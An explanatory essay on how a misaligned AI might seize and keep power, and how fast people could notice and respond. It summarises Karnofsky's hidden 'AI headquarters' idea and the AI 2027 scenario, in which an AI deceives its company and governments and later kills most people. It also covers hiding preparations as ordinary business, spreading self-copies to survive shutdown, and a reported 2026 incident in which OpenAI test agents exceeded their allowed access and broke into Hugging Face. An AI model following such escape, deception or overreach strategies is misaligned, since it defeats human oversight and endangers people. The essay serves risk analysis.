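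People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run computers, do research and eventually build military equipment. Human allies could rent or buy it in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to recognise. The AIs could also stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. If people had already put AI in charge of enough military drones, the AIs might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

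A headquarters could start small and use its earnings to buy more computers and factories. In time it might become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today. This could take months or years, but the AIs could wait. Karnofsky compares them to a discontented population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning. Meanwhile, companies would keep adding AIs because they were profitable, and would put them in charge of more machines.

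Karnofsky thinks running fewer AIs would not remove the danger. If people used only a small part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, one escaped system could rent or hack some of the rest, run a few copies of itself to earn money, and use that money to pay for more copies.

The argument is persuasive about numbers, but it assumes that the AIs cooperate against people. If their goals differed, or if many of them did what their owners wanted, a count of all AIs would greatly overstate the attackers' strength. Karnofsky also doesn't estimate how long a headquarters would take to build enough robots and weapons to win.

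### The build-up in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for a wait of this kind. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American AI company called OpenBrain presses on despite signs that its AI is misaligned.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that thinks about 50 times faster than people and secretly works against the company |
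| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 and gather power for it |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is on sale to the public and advises the government |
| End of 2028 | New industrial zones in the United States and China make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a deal between their countries that serves the AIs instead |
| Mid-2030 | The AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours |

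By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it decides to wait and make itself useful. It tells the American military that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments suspend regulations in special economic zones, and investors put in trillions of dollars. Agent-5 directs the displaced workers who build the factories.

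*AI 2027* notes that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The deal with the Chinese AI also makes another major power unlikely to intervene.

In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the decision to wait and the attack, so the takeover is slow but ends quickly. The AI still has to wait for factories and robots, but its opponents pay for them and nobody in power treats them as a threat. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Physical delays postpone the attack until 2030, but they don't give people until then to respond.

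Waiting is also risky for an AI. OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence against Agent-4 in September 2027, and in the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the country brings in outside oversight before the build-up starts. A company might also replace a patient AI with a newer one that has different goals, or a rival AI might act first. An AI that expected to lose its position within months might prefer a risky coup to a safer plan that took years.

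The scenario's schedule has held up fairly well so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by members of the *AI 2027* team, puts real progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario slowed in proportion, the attack would come in 2031 or 2032 instead of mid-2030. But that estimate is based mostly on AI software, computing and revenue, so it is weak evidence on whether factories could keep up.

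### Robots and armies in 2026

A million robots a month would be almost 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), reports just over 600,000 installations worldwide that year. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) puts the US total at 38,000.

| Robots | Monthly average |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in the United States, 2025 | About 3,200 |
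| Professional service robots shipped worldwide, 2025 | About 21,000 |
| Industrial robots installed worldwide, 2025 | About 50,000 |
| All robots made in the zones at the end of 2028 in *AI 2027* | 1,000,000 |

Going from 50,000 robots a month to a million a month is a twentyfold increase. Industrial robot installations grew 11% in 2025. The increase would take almost 29 years at that rate, or a little over four years if the monthly number doubled every year.

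*AI 2027* allows about a year for the increase in robot production, so most of it would have to come from converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War. This is conceivable because the car industry builds roughly 7.5 million vehicles a month. But Ford took about three years to get from breaking ground at its Willow Run plant to making a bomber an hour. Even with AI managing every detail, reaching a million capable robots a month by the end of the first year looks too fast.

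Today's robots would also be of limited use to an AI that took them over. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, but most are arms that do a narrow job, such as welding, in one place. Manufacturers shipped about 250,000 professional service robots that year, and the largest group, about 117,000, moved goods around warehouses and similar places. In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues described the market for humanoid robots as still nascent.

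Governments are nevertheless trying to build more robots without prompting from a misaligned AI. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of Chinese industry for the sake of economic growth. China already has about 2 million industrial robots.

Militaries have automated some tasks much further than others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that they already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. Ukraine made more than 2 million drones in 2024, but human pilots flew most of them. People also had to charge, arm and launch them, and they typically stayed in the air for less than an hour. Almost all tanks, warships and combat aircraft still have human crews or rely on human controllers.

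An AI in 2026 would therefore have to take control of an army mainly through the people in it. It could deceive commanders, forge orders or help one faction against another. Taking control by changing the software in an army's machines would become more realistic as armies replaced soldiers with robots.

### Electricity, repairs and chips without people

Killing or driving away the population would leave an AI with nobody to maintain its computers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that extinction could come quickly after a seizure. Different parts of the infrastructure would fail at very different speeds. These are rough estimates:

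| What the AI relies on | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|
| Gas-fired power stations | Hours to days after the pipelines lose pressure |
| Diesel for a data centre's backup generators | 1 to 3 days |
| Coal stored beside a power station | Weeks to a few months, if machines can run the station |
| Solar panels and batteries | Years, with falling output |
| AI chips | Half still working after about seven and a half years |

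The estimate for chips comes from Meta, which trained an AI model on 16,384 of them in 2024. In 54 days it recorded 220 faults in the chips and their memory, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. If each fault destroyed a chip and the rate *δ* stayed constant, half would be left after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\delta} = \frac{0.693}{0.09} \approx 7.7 \text{ years}$$

The unrounded rate gives 7.6 years. The actual time could be longer if the cooling and power supply kept working, because some faulty chips would work again after a restart.

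An AI would therefore need electricity and repairs almost at once, but could go without new chips for several years. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build when its suppliers are intact. The existing chips might last long enough for the AI to replace them, but only if it could also rebuild the rest of the supply chain. ASML alone has about 5,000 suppliers, and being able to make nearly every part of a chip factory would not be enough to build one.

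The AI could also run on less hardware. Ten thousand AI chips use about 15 megawatts, including cooling. A 75-megawatt solar farm with enough batteries could supply that on average, and solar farms of this size already exist. A few hundred capable repair robots might keep such a site running for years, a far smaller task than running the world economy.

Shrinking would let the AI survive but make its growth very slow. If the AI restarted with 10,000 robots and doubled them every year, it would take ten years to reach 10 million. The first doublings would probably take longer, because the robots would have to reopen idle mines and power stations. Any surviving people would have those years to attack the site.

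Replacing people from the start would take many more robots. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, ASML more than 40,000, and American electric utilities about 400,000. Mines, chemical plants, ports and thousands of smaller suppliers would bring the total into the millions. Making a million robots a month for 18 months would be enough, if each robot could do a skilled person's job. The need for so many robots helps explain the order of events in *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, after it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

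As the AI became less dependent on people during a long build-up, people would also become less able to do without the robots. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots take over most repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer carried out RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

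The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. For nuclear war, it considered an AI with a formal role in launch decisions, one that deceived the people in charge, and one that took control of the weapons without permission. Missiles can cross the world in about half an hour, so speed was not the obstacle. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that even the world's roughly 12,000 warheads together could not directly hit all of humanity's scattered population, make all farmland radioactive, or put as much ash into the air as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

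The RAND team could not rule out extinction by disease. It thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's warning that by the time most people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then have lost its human workers while it still had a lot to do, including reaching the isolated communities.

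Heating the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. According to the study, a few hundred million tonnes of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. People make more plastic than that every year, so producing that much gas is not impossible, but it would require a very large chemical industry and years of concealment. At a hypothetical 10 million tonnes a year, making 300 million tonnes would take 30 years.

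Combining methods would ease some of these limits. According to the study, as reported by The Sociable, a disease might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres followed. A collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. It is a weaker objection to the study's claim that an AI would need physical reach, because an unfamiliar weapon would also have to reach isolated people and leave the AI with working infrastructure.

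The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule, so extinction could come long after a takeover. The RAND study is therefore good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause quickly with existing systems, but it doesn't establish a minimum time for a takeover.

### Control over living workers

An AI that kept people alive could leave power plants, mines and chip factories to the staff who run them now. Most of these people might keep working for ordinary wages, without knowing or caring who owned their employer. AI direction could even make them more productive. The AI's need for upkeep would then cause no delay between seizing power and using it.

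People might also give up much of this control voluntarily. Growiec and Prettner argue that companies which let AI make decisions will have lower costs, so their competitors will have to do the same or go out of business. They expect the change to be irreversible, because AI's abilities will grow much faster than people's. Extinction could come with the takeover or long afterwards, perhaps when the AI gained a new capability. But their model assumes that energy and other equipment never limit growth, so it can't show whether control would become irreversible before the AI had enough robots to replace its human workers.

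Until then, the workers would have some power over the AI. They could strike or sabotage equipment, and power station operators could cut the electricity without weapons. The AI would have to keep the workers paid, deceived, divided or afraid for as long as it depended on them. This could work for a long time, since far less capable rulers have stayed in power for decades by such means, but it could still fail if enough workers refused to cooperate.

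During the German occupation of the Netherlands, most railway workers kept the trains running for more than four years, including the trains that deported Jews to the camps. But in September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a strike to help the Allied advance, and about 30,000 of them stopped work until the liberation. Germany brought in its own railway staff to run military trains, whereas an AI without enough robots would have no replacements to send.

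## Whether dispersed people and weapons could survive an attack

A misaligned AI that took over one government, or one region's machines, would still face people and weapons in places it did not control. Being spread out helps only if the attacker can't reach every site before the survivors act, the sites don't share a weakness, and the survivors can still affect the outcome. A hundred remote villages might survive an attack but be unable to threaten an AI that ran the rest of the world.

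### The odds that something survives

Suppose an attacker strikes *n* sites and each has a chance *p* of surviving, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 sites, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one site survives.

The calculation fails if one event can disable every site. Suppose all 100 run the same control software, and there is a probability *c* that the attacker knows a flaw that shuts them all down. The chance that at least one survives is now

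$$P = (1-c)\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

If *c* is 50%, the chance falls from 99.4% to 49.7%. Adding more sites barely improves it, but using different software does.

| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | Chance that at least one site survives |
|---|---|
| 100 sites with no shared weakness | 99.4% |
| 100 sites with a 50% chance of a common-cause failure | 49.7% |
| 1,000 sites with the same shared weakness | 50.0% |
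| Two groups of 50, each with its own separate 50% weakness | 71.0% |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that essential institutions could fail together if they came to depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. An intelligent attacker would look for such a shared weakness, which an accident would expose only by chance.

The survivors may also be too few. On average, five of the 100 sites survive. If a radio network needed at least ten sites to work, its chance of surviving would be 2.8%, even if the sites shared no weakness.

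The formula also assumes that all the sites are attacked at once. If the attacker could reach only ten sites a day, people at the last ones would have more than a week to hide, warn others or hit back.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear forces are the best real-world test of dispersal. Governments have spent decades building weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities. This ability to retaliate is called a second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

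A country that used AI to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might gain decisive control over them, and so might a misaligned AI in charge of that country's forces. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think taking away that ability would be extremely hard. They told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the links that carry launch orders, or stop the surviving missiles in flight. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is less confident, and estimates in the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country could be ready to disarm a rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

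Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly rely on sound, but modern submarines are very quiet and the ocean is noisy. Submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

A submarine depends on this uncertainty, because it is neither fast nor hard to destroy. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy one from 2.25 miles away, or 3.6 km. If a submarine moves at speed *v* and the attacker last knew its position a time *t* ago, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. Covering that circle with explosions that each have a lethal radius *r* takes at least

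$$N \approx \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

The table assumes a speed of 5 knots, or about 9 km/h.

| Time since the attacker last knew the position | Distance the submarine could have gone | Explosions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.5 km | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 4.6 km | At least 2 |
| 1 hour | 9 km | At least 7 |
| 1 day | 222 km | About 3,800 |

An attacker that could follow every submarine continuously would need very few warheads, but if it lost track of a single submarine for a day, it would need roughly twice as many as the United States or Russia keeps deployed.

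The United States came close to this in the Cold War. It listened for Soviet submarines with underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, tapped Soviet cables, and sent its own submarines to follow the Soviet ones. Pimpale quotes an American admiral who said that in the mid-1980s the navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Winter-Levy agrees that the navy was good at tracking them for a time, but says it was not good enough for a disarming attack. The ability seems to have faded since then. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

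Pimpale thinks AI could help a country find nearly all of its rival's submarines within two to four years. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers, which can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Crews could respond by going deeper and slower, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or hiding under sea ice, which neither kind of satellite can see through. Pimpale estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work, so crews couldn't expect better ones in time.

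Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide these under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. A truck that drives at 40 km/h for half an hour could be anywhere within 20 km of where it started, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if roads run in every direction. Doubling its speed quadruples that area, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster trucks among the cheap countermeasures. But both countries keep their trucks in garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so a surprise attack could destroy them before they dispersed.

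### Warning and launch orders

Missiles in silos can't hide, so they survive only if their owner launches them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Satellites or radars have to detect the attack, leaders have to judge whether it is real, and their order has to reach the crews. Pimpale gives rough times for the steps that matter most:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China | 30 minutes |
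| Missile from a submarine near the coast to a target far inland | Up to 10 minutes |
| The same missile to a target near the coast | Under 5 minutes |
| Leaders assess the attack and order a response | At least 15 minutes |
| Backup commanders take over after the capital is destroyed | Probably more than 30 minutes |

Leaders would have at most about 15 minutes to spare in a land-based attack and none in an attack from nearby submarines. The attack would probably destroy many silos, and the second strike would then depend on submarines and trucks.

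Cutting off orders to dispersed forces might not stop them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers up to 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Pimpale writes that it only passed the authority to launch to people in a bunker. Either way, survivors could act without their government.

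Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most likely way for AI to weaken these systems, because it might delay a response while the attacker searched for the remaining weapons. But the attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered test could look like the start of a war.

### Where the two estimates part

Lalwani, Winter-Levy and Pimpale agree that the outcome depends on whether an attacker can improve faster than its rivals can adapt. They disagree about how much AI would speed up building and about how many surviving weapons an attacker could tolerate.

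Pimpale's estimate assumes that AI makes military equipment far cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests a tenfold reduction in cost by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work. The evidence comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where production makes up 31 to 51% of spending and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level, so a tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some of that, since engineers do part of the production work and component prices include suppliers' research, but the accounts still support a threefold saving better than a tenfold one.

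AI software may be advancing faster than he predicted. In the longer essay, he expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster progress in software does less to speed up the parts of the plan that need thousands of satellites and missiles.

How many survivors an attacker could tolerate matters even more. The interview summary in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives their view that a 95% effective first strike would change little, because the remaining 5% of weapons could still do terrible damage. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5% would be 30. A single American submarine can carry far more than that. Some American strategists disagree, and see a real difference between losing two cities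 and losing twenty.

In Pimpale's scenario, missile defenses shoot down the missiles that survivors launch. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it, if the misses were independent, but would use up all 44 on 11 warheads. Pimpale therefore imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. If each orbiting interceptor weighed as much as those in Lair and colleagues' model, launching them all would take about 4,100 Falcon 9 flights, or 25 years at the 2025 rate. Starship would need about 700 flights, so the estimate of two to five years depends on Starship, or something like it, flying hundreds of times a year.

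A fleet that large would also be hard to hide. Pimpale's easiest version of the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. He suggests disguising orbital weapons as something else, such as a space data centre. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might never notice if AI got better at analysing intelligence that a country already collected. The rival would notice sensors spreading across the oceans or a huge missile shield. The preparations that are easiest to hide are therefore unlikely to be enough by themselves, and building anything that might be enough would give rivals years to respond.

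The attacker also has to succeed at several things at once. The shorter essay lists six, including destroying all the silos and finding the submarines. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, all six would succeed only 53% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the same radar satellites could be used to look for both submarines and trucks. A single breakthrough in detection could therefore expose several forces that look well diversified.

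Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger case for the first year or two of an AI lead, when the attacker would still lack most of the equipment. Their case weakens if the lead lasts longer and the rival does little in response. They accept that very fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods before other countries adapted.

### An AI with no cities to lose

Deterrence works by making an attack cost more than it is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

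$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the enemy retaliates. With a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth at least 102 units. If retaliation would do only 1 unit of damage, a prize of 3 units is enough.

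The threat of retaliation might not deter a misaligned AI, since it would have no population to protect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might make no sense against an AI that people couldn't control, especially once it could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. Before then, a cautious AI might avoid nuclear war for its own sake, because war would destroy the power stations, chip factories and repair crews it still depended on.

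States can also threaten AI systems more directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power avoids pursuing destabilising AI projects because its rivals could sabotage them. But that threat targets governments, which can decide to stop a project. An AI that had already escaped might not care what happened to the project.

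If an AI needed human leaders to order a nuclear attack, ordinary deterrence would apply, because those leaders would fear retaliation against their own cities. The AI would have to deceive them about the risk or get control of the weapons itself.

Surviving weapons could also destroy the data centres of an AI that ignored threats, but people would then have to bomb places where they or their allies lived. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and Pimpale warns that a missile attack there could look like an attempt to kill the government. If the AI was running in twenty countries, it would also be unclear where to aim.

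Some measures that protect a second strike could help a misaligned AI. Faster launch decisions leave less time to spot a false alarm, and giving more officers the authority to launch gives the AI more people to deceive. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. An AI that could forge a more convincing alarm might get nuclear powers to destroy one another's forces. Submarines reduce this danger, because a country that trusts them to survive can wait for proof of an attack.

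### Islands and other refuges

Distance protects people from infection much better than from aircraft or missiles. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with about 240 inhabitants and no airport, is roughly a week by ship from Cape Town, which is long enough for many infections to cause symptoms on board. But an aircraft with enough range could cover the roughly 2,800 km in under four hours, and a ballistic missile could do so in about 15 minutes.

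Places like these would make extinction harder to cause but would do little to prevent decisive control, because an AI could leave most of them alone.

Larger refuges could do more, but they depend more on trade. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel, so its farmers would have to ration fuel within months if tankers stopped coming. A missile submarine can make its own fresh water and oxygen, but its crew usually runs short of food after about three months. Refuges would last longer if people stocked them before an attack with spare parts, seeds, medicines and equipment that works without the internet.

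### The Moon and Mars

Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars yet, so neither is a refuge today. A future settlement would be days or months from Earth by spacecraft, but a radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds and Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. If a settlement ran the same software as Earth and accepted updates by radio, an AI could attack it long before a ship could arrive. The settlers could protect themselves by checking every update or refusing them all, though they might then have to maintain life-support software without help.

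An AI might not have to attack a distant settlement if it could cut off its supplies. Suppose a Mars settlement of 1,000 people needed a tonne of supplies per person each year. Launch windows are about 26 months apart, so each delivery would have to bring roughly 2,200 tonnes. If the AI stopped one delivery, the settlers would have to make their stocks last 52 months. If it stopped all of them, the settlers would have to make everything themselves, including computer chips, which no country now makes entirely on its own.

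A settlement that could do this would be a much better refuge than an island, because any physical attack would take months to arrive and the settlers could see it coming. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers much larger migrations, notes that many separate space habitats would provide redundancy. But it also warns that settlers around another star could diverge from their home civilisation in ideas and technology and come into conflict with it.

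### Whether distance favours striking first

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks this danger could be extreme between stars, and argues in *Colder Wars* that mutual assured destruction will not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. An attacker could devastate a planet by hitting it with an asteroid or small moon moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The object could come from any direction, and the victim might see it too late to respond. Blowing it up on the way would leave fragments with nearly the same total energy.

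How much warning the victim gets depends on the object's speed. If it leaves from a distance *d* at a fraction *β* of the speed of light *c*, light from its launch arrives ahead of it by

$$w = \frac{d}{c}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

An object launched from a star four light-years away would give four years' warning at half the speed of light and about 15 days' warning at 99% of it. Reaching these speeds would take enormous energy, and Gwern accepts that no known design could reach them.

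Gwern also argues that the victim may not know who attacked. On Earth, satellites can detect where a missile came from, and chemical traces can show who made a bomb. But an interstellar attacker could use a comet stolen from the victim's own outer solar system or from a third party's. The survivors might then retaliate against the wrong star, which would undermine the deterrent effect of a second strike.

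Gwern's essay considers several replies. A planet can dig deep shelters, cool its lasers with oceans and build far bigger weapons than a ship can carry. It could also hide a fleet in deep space that attacks if a regular signal from home stops, much as a missile submarine might. Gwern answers that an asteroid could carry lasers too and would only need to survive until it hit, but concedes that it is unclear which side would have the advantage.

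The argument is much weaker for Mars. A spacecraft at 20 km/s travels at less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the settlers could have warning for nearly the whole journey. Gwern notes that telescopes could see even small manoeuvres by a craft like the Space Shuttle from as far away as the asteroid belt. There would also be few suspects for an attack. Distance within the solar system therefore gives defenders time to respond to an attack by spacecraft, but not to a software attack.

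Some of the reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. A settlement that is small and dependent now might be a serious opponent in fifty years, so an AI that had won on Earth would have a reason to act against it early. The settlers would have a similar reason to act before the AI's industry grew.

### Copies of the AI

Dispersal helps an AI at least as much as it helps people. If copies were running in 100 data centres and the authorities had an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one surviving. Even if the authorities had a 99% chance of stopping each copy, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one surviving. To get that below 1%, they would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each copy.

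A single surviving copy of the AI could also recover much faster than a group of people. If each copy took a little over two hours to send itself to another computer, there could be a thousand within a day. A few thousand human survivors would need about 21 doublings to reach the present world population, which would take more than 500 years at one doubling every 25 years.

The AI could recover this quickly only if it had enough suitable computers, since a stored copy does nothing until someone loads it. Destroying data centres would therefore reduce what the AI could do, even if some copies escaped. But Pimpale points out that bombing them mainly prevents the training of new models, since existing ones take little computing power to run. A few overlooked sites might be enough for an AI to keep planning and earning money, though not to direct millions of robots.

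Identical copies also share their weaknesses. A method engineers found for detecting or disabling one copy might work on all of them, and many copies could depend on the same cloud company or power grid. The AI could protect itself by making its copies different from one another and running them on different systems. But if their goals also began to differ, some might stop cooperating with the rest.

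## How quickly people could notice and respond

Before it has copies and machines in many places, a misaligned AI is much easier to stop. People have to notice that something is wrong, agree on the cause, decide what to do and then do it, all within the response window. If each step waits for the one before, the response takes

$$t_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{agree}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

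In practice, these times vary widely. In March 2020, Russian intelligence began hiding a back door in updates to Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds that large organisations use to manage their networks. Nobody found it until December, and the US government formally blamed Russian intelligence four months after that.

Decisions can be much quicker when one authority is in charge. American air traffic controllers realised at about 8:25 a.m. on 11 September 2001 that hijackers had taken an airliner. Eighty minutes later, the aviation authority ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. About 4,500 did, nearly all within three hours.

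Carrying out a decision is slow if someone has to visit every machine. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and getting 97% of them running again took about six days.

Three of the quick cases in the table come from 2026 and involve OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

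| Step | A quick case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 minutes (OpenAI, September 2026) | 9 months (SolarWinds) |
| Agreeing on the cause | 1 day (OpenAI, July 2026) | 4 months (SolarWinds) |
| Deciding | 80 minutes (grounding aircraft, 2001) | 2 months (from identifying the COVID virus to Italy's national lockdown) |
| Acting | 35 seconds (OpenAI's halt system) | 6 days or more (CrowdStrike) |

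The quick cases add up to just over a day, and agreeing on the cause takes nearly all of it. The slow cases add up to about 15 months. People can save time by acting before they agree on the cause, if they are willing to risk stopping something harmless.

### Which preparations people could see

Some preparations for a takeover would be hard to hide, while others might leave no trace that anyone was looking for.

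| Preparation | What outsiders could see | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Building factories or data centres | Satellite photographs, planning applications | Companies build them all the time |
| Using a lot of electricity | Requests for grid connections, gas turbines | AI companies need it |
| Ordering chips or robots in bulk | Suppliers' order books, customs records | Customers want them |
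| Launching satellites | Warnings to ships and aircraft, radar tracking | Internet and imaging companies need them |
| Gaining access to software | Often nothing for months | Routine maintenance |
| Gaining influence over people | Often nothing for years | Advice, lobbying or friendship |

Influence over people can stay hidden longest. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994, even though he spent far more than his salary.

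People can also see preparations without understanding their purpose. Commercial satellites photographed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022, but the photographs couldn't show whether Russia had decided to attack. The United States warned publicly that an attack was coming, yet several European governments doubted it until the last days.

Ordinary business makes the problem worse because there is so much of it. Suppose that inspectors check 1,000 large building projects, one of which is part of a takeover. Their test catches a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. They can expect about 50 false alarms, so the chance that any particular flagged project is the dangerous one is

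$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 1.8\%$$

People can recognize a dangerous project from its construction only if it looks different from an ordinary one. A misaligned AI might run a profitable robot factory that fills its orders and pays its taxes. If the same factory would exist without the AI's plan, its construction is not evidence of the plan. Inspectors would have to examine the software that controls the robots or find out who can change it.

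### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to pass a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Their activity produced warnings for weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

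| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decided they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage and closed some of the gaps |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents got back onto the internet |
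| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of research models that had done most of it |

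METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates the agents' main collaboration to 8–13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

More than eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had noticed the attack sooner but did not know who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI owned the attacking models and had the records, but it hadn't connected those records to the attack.

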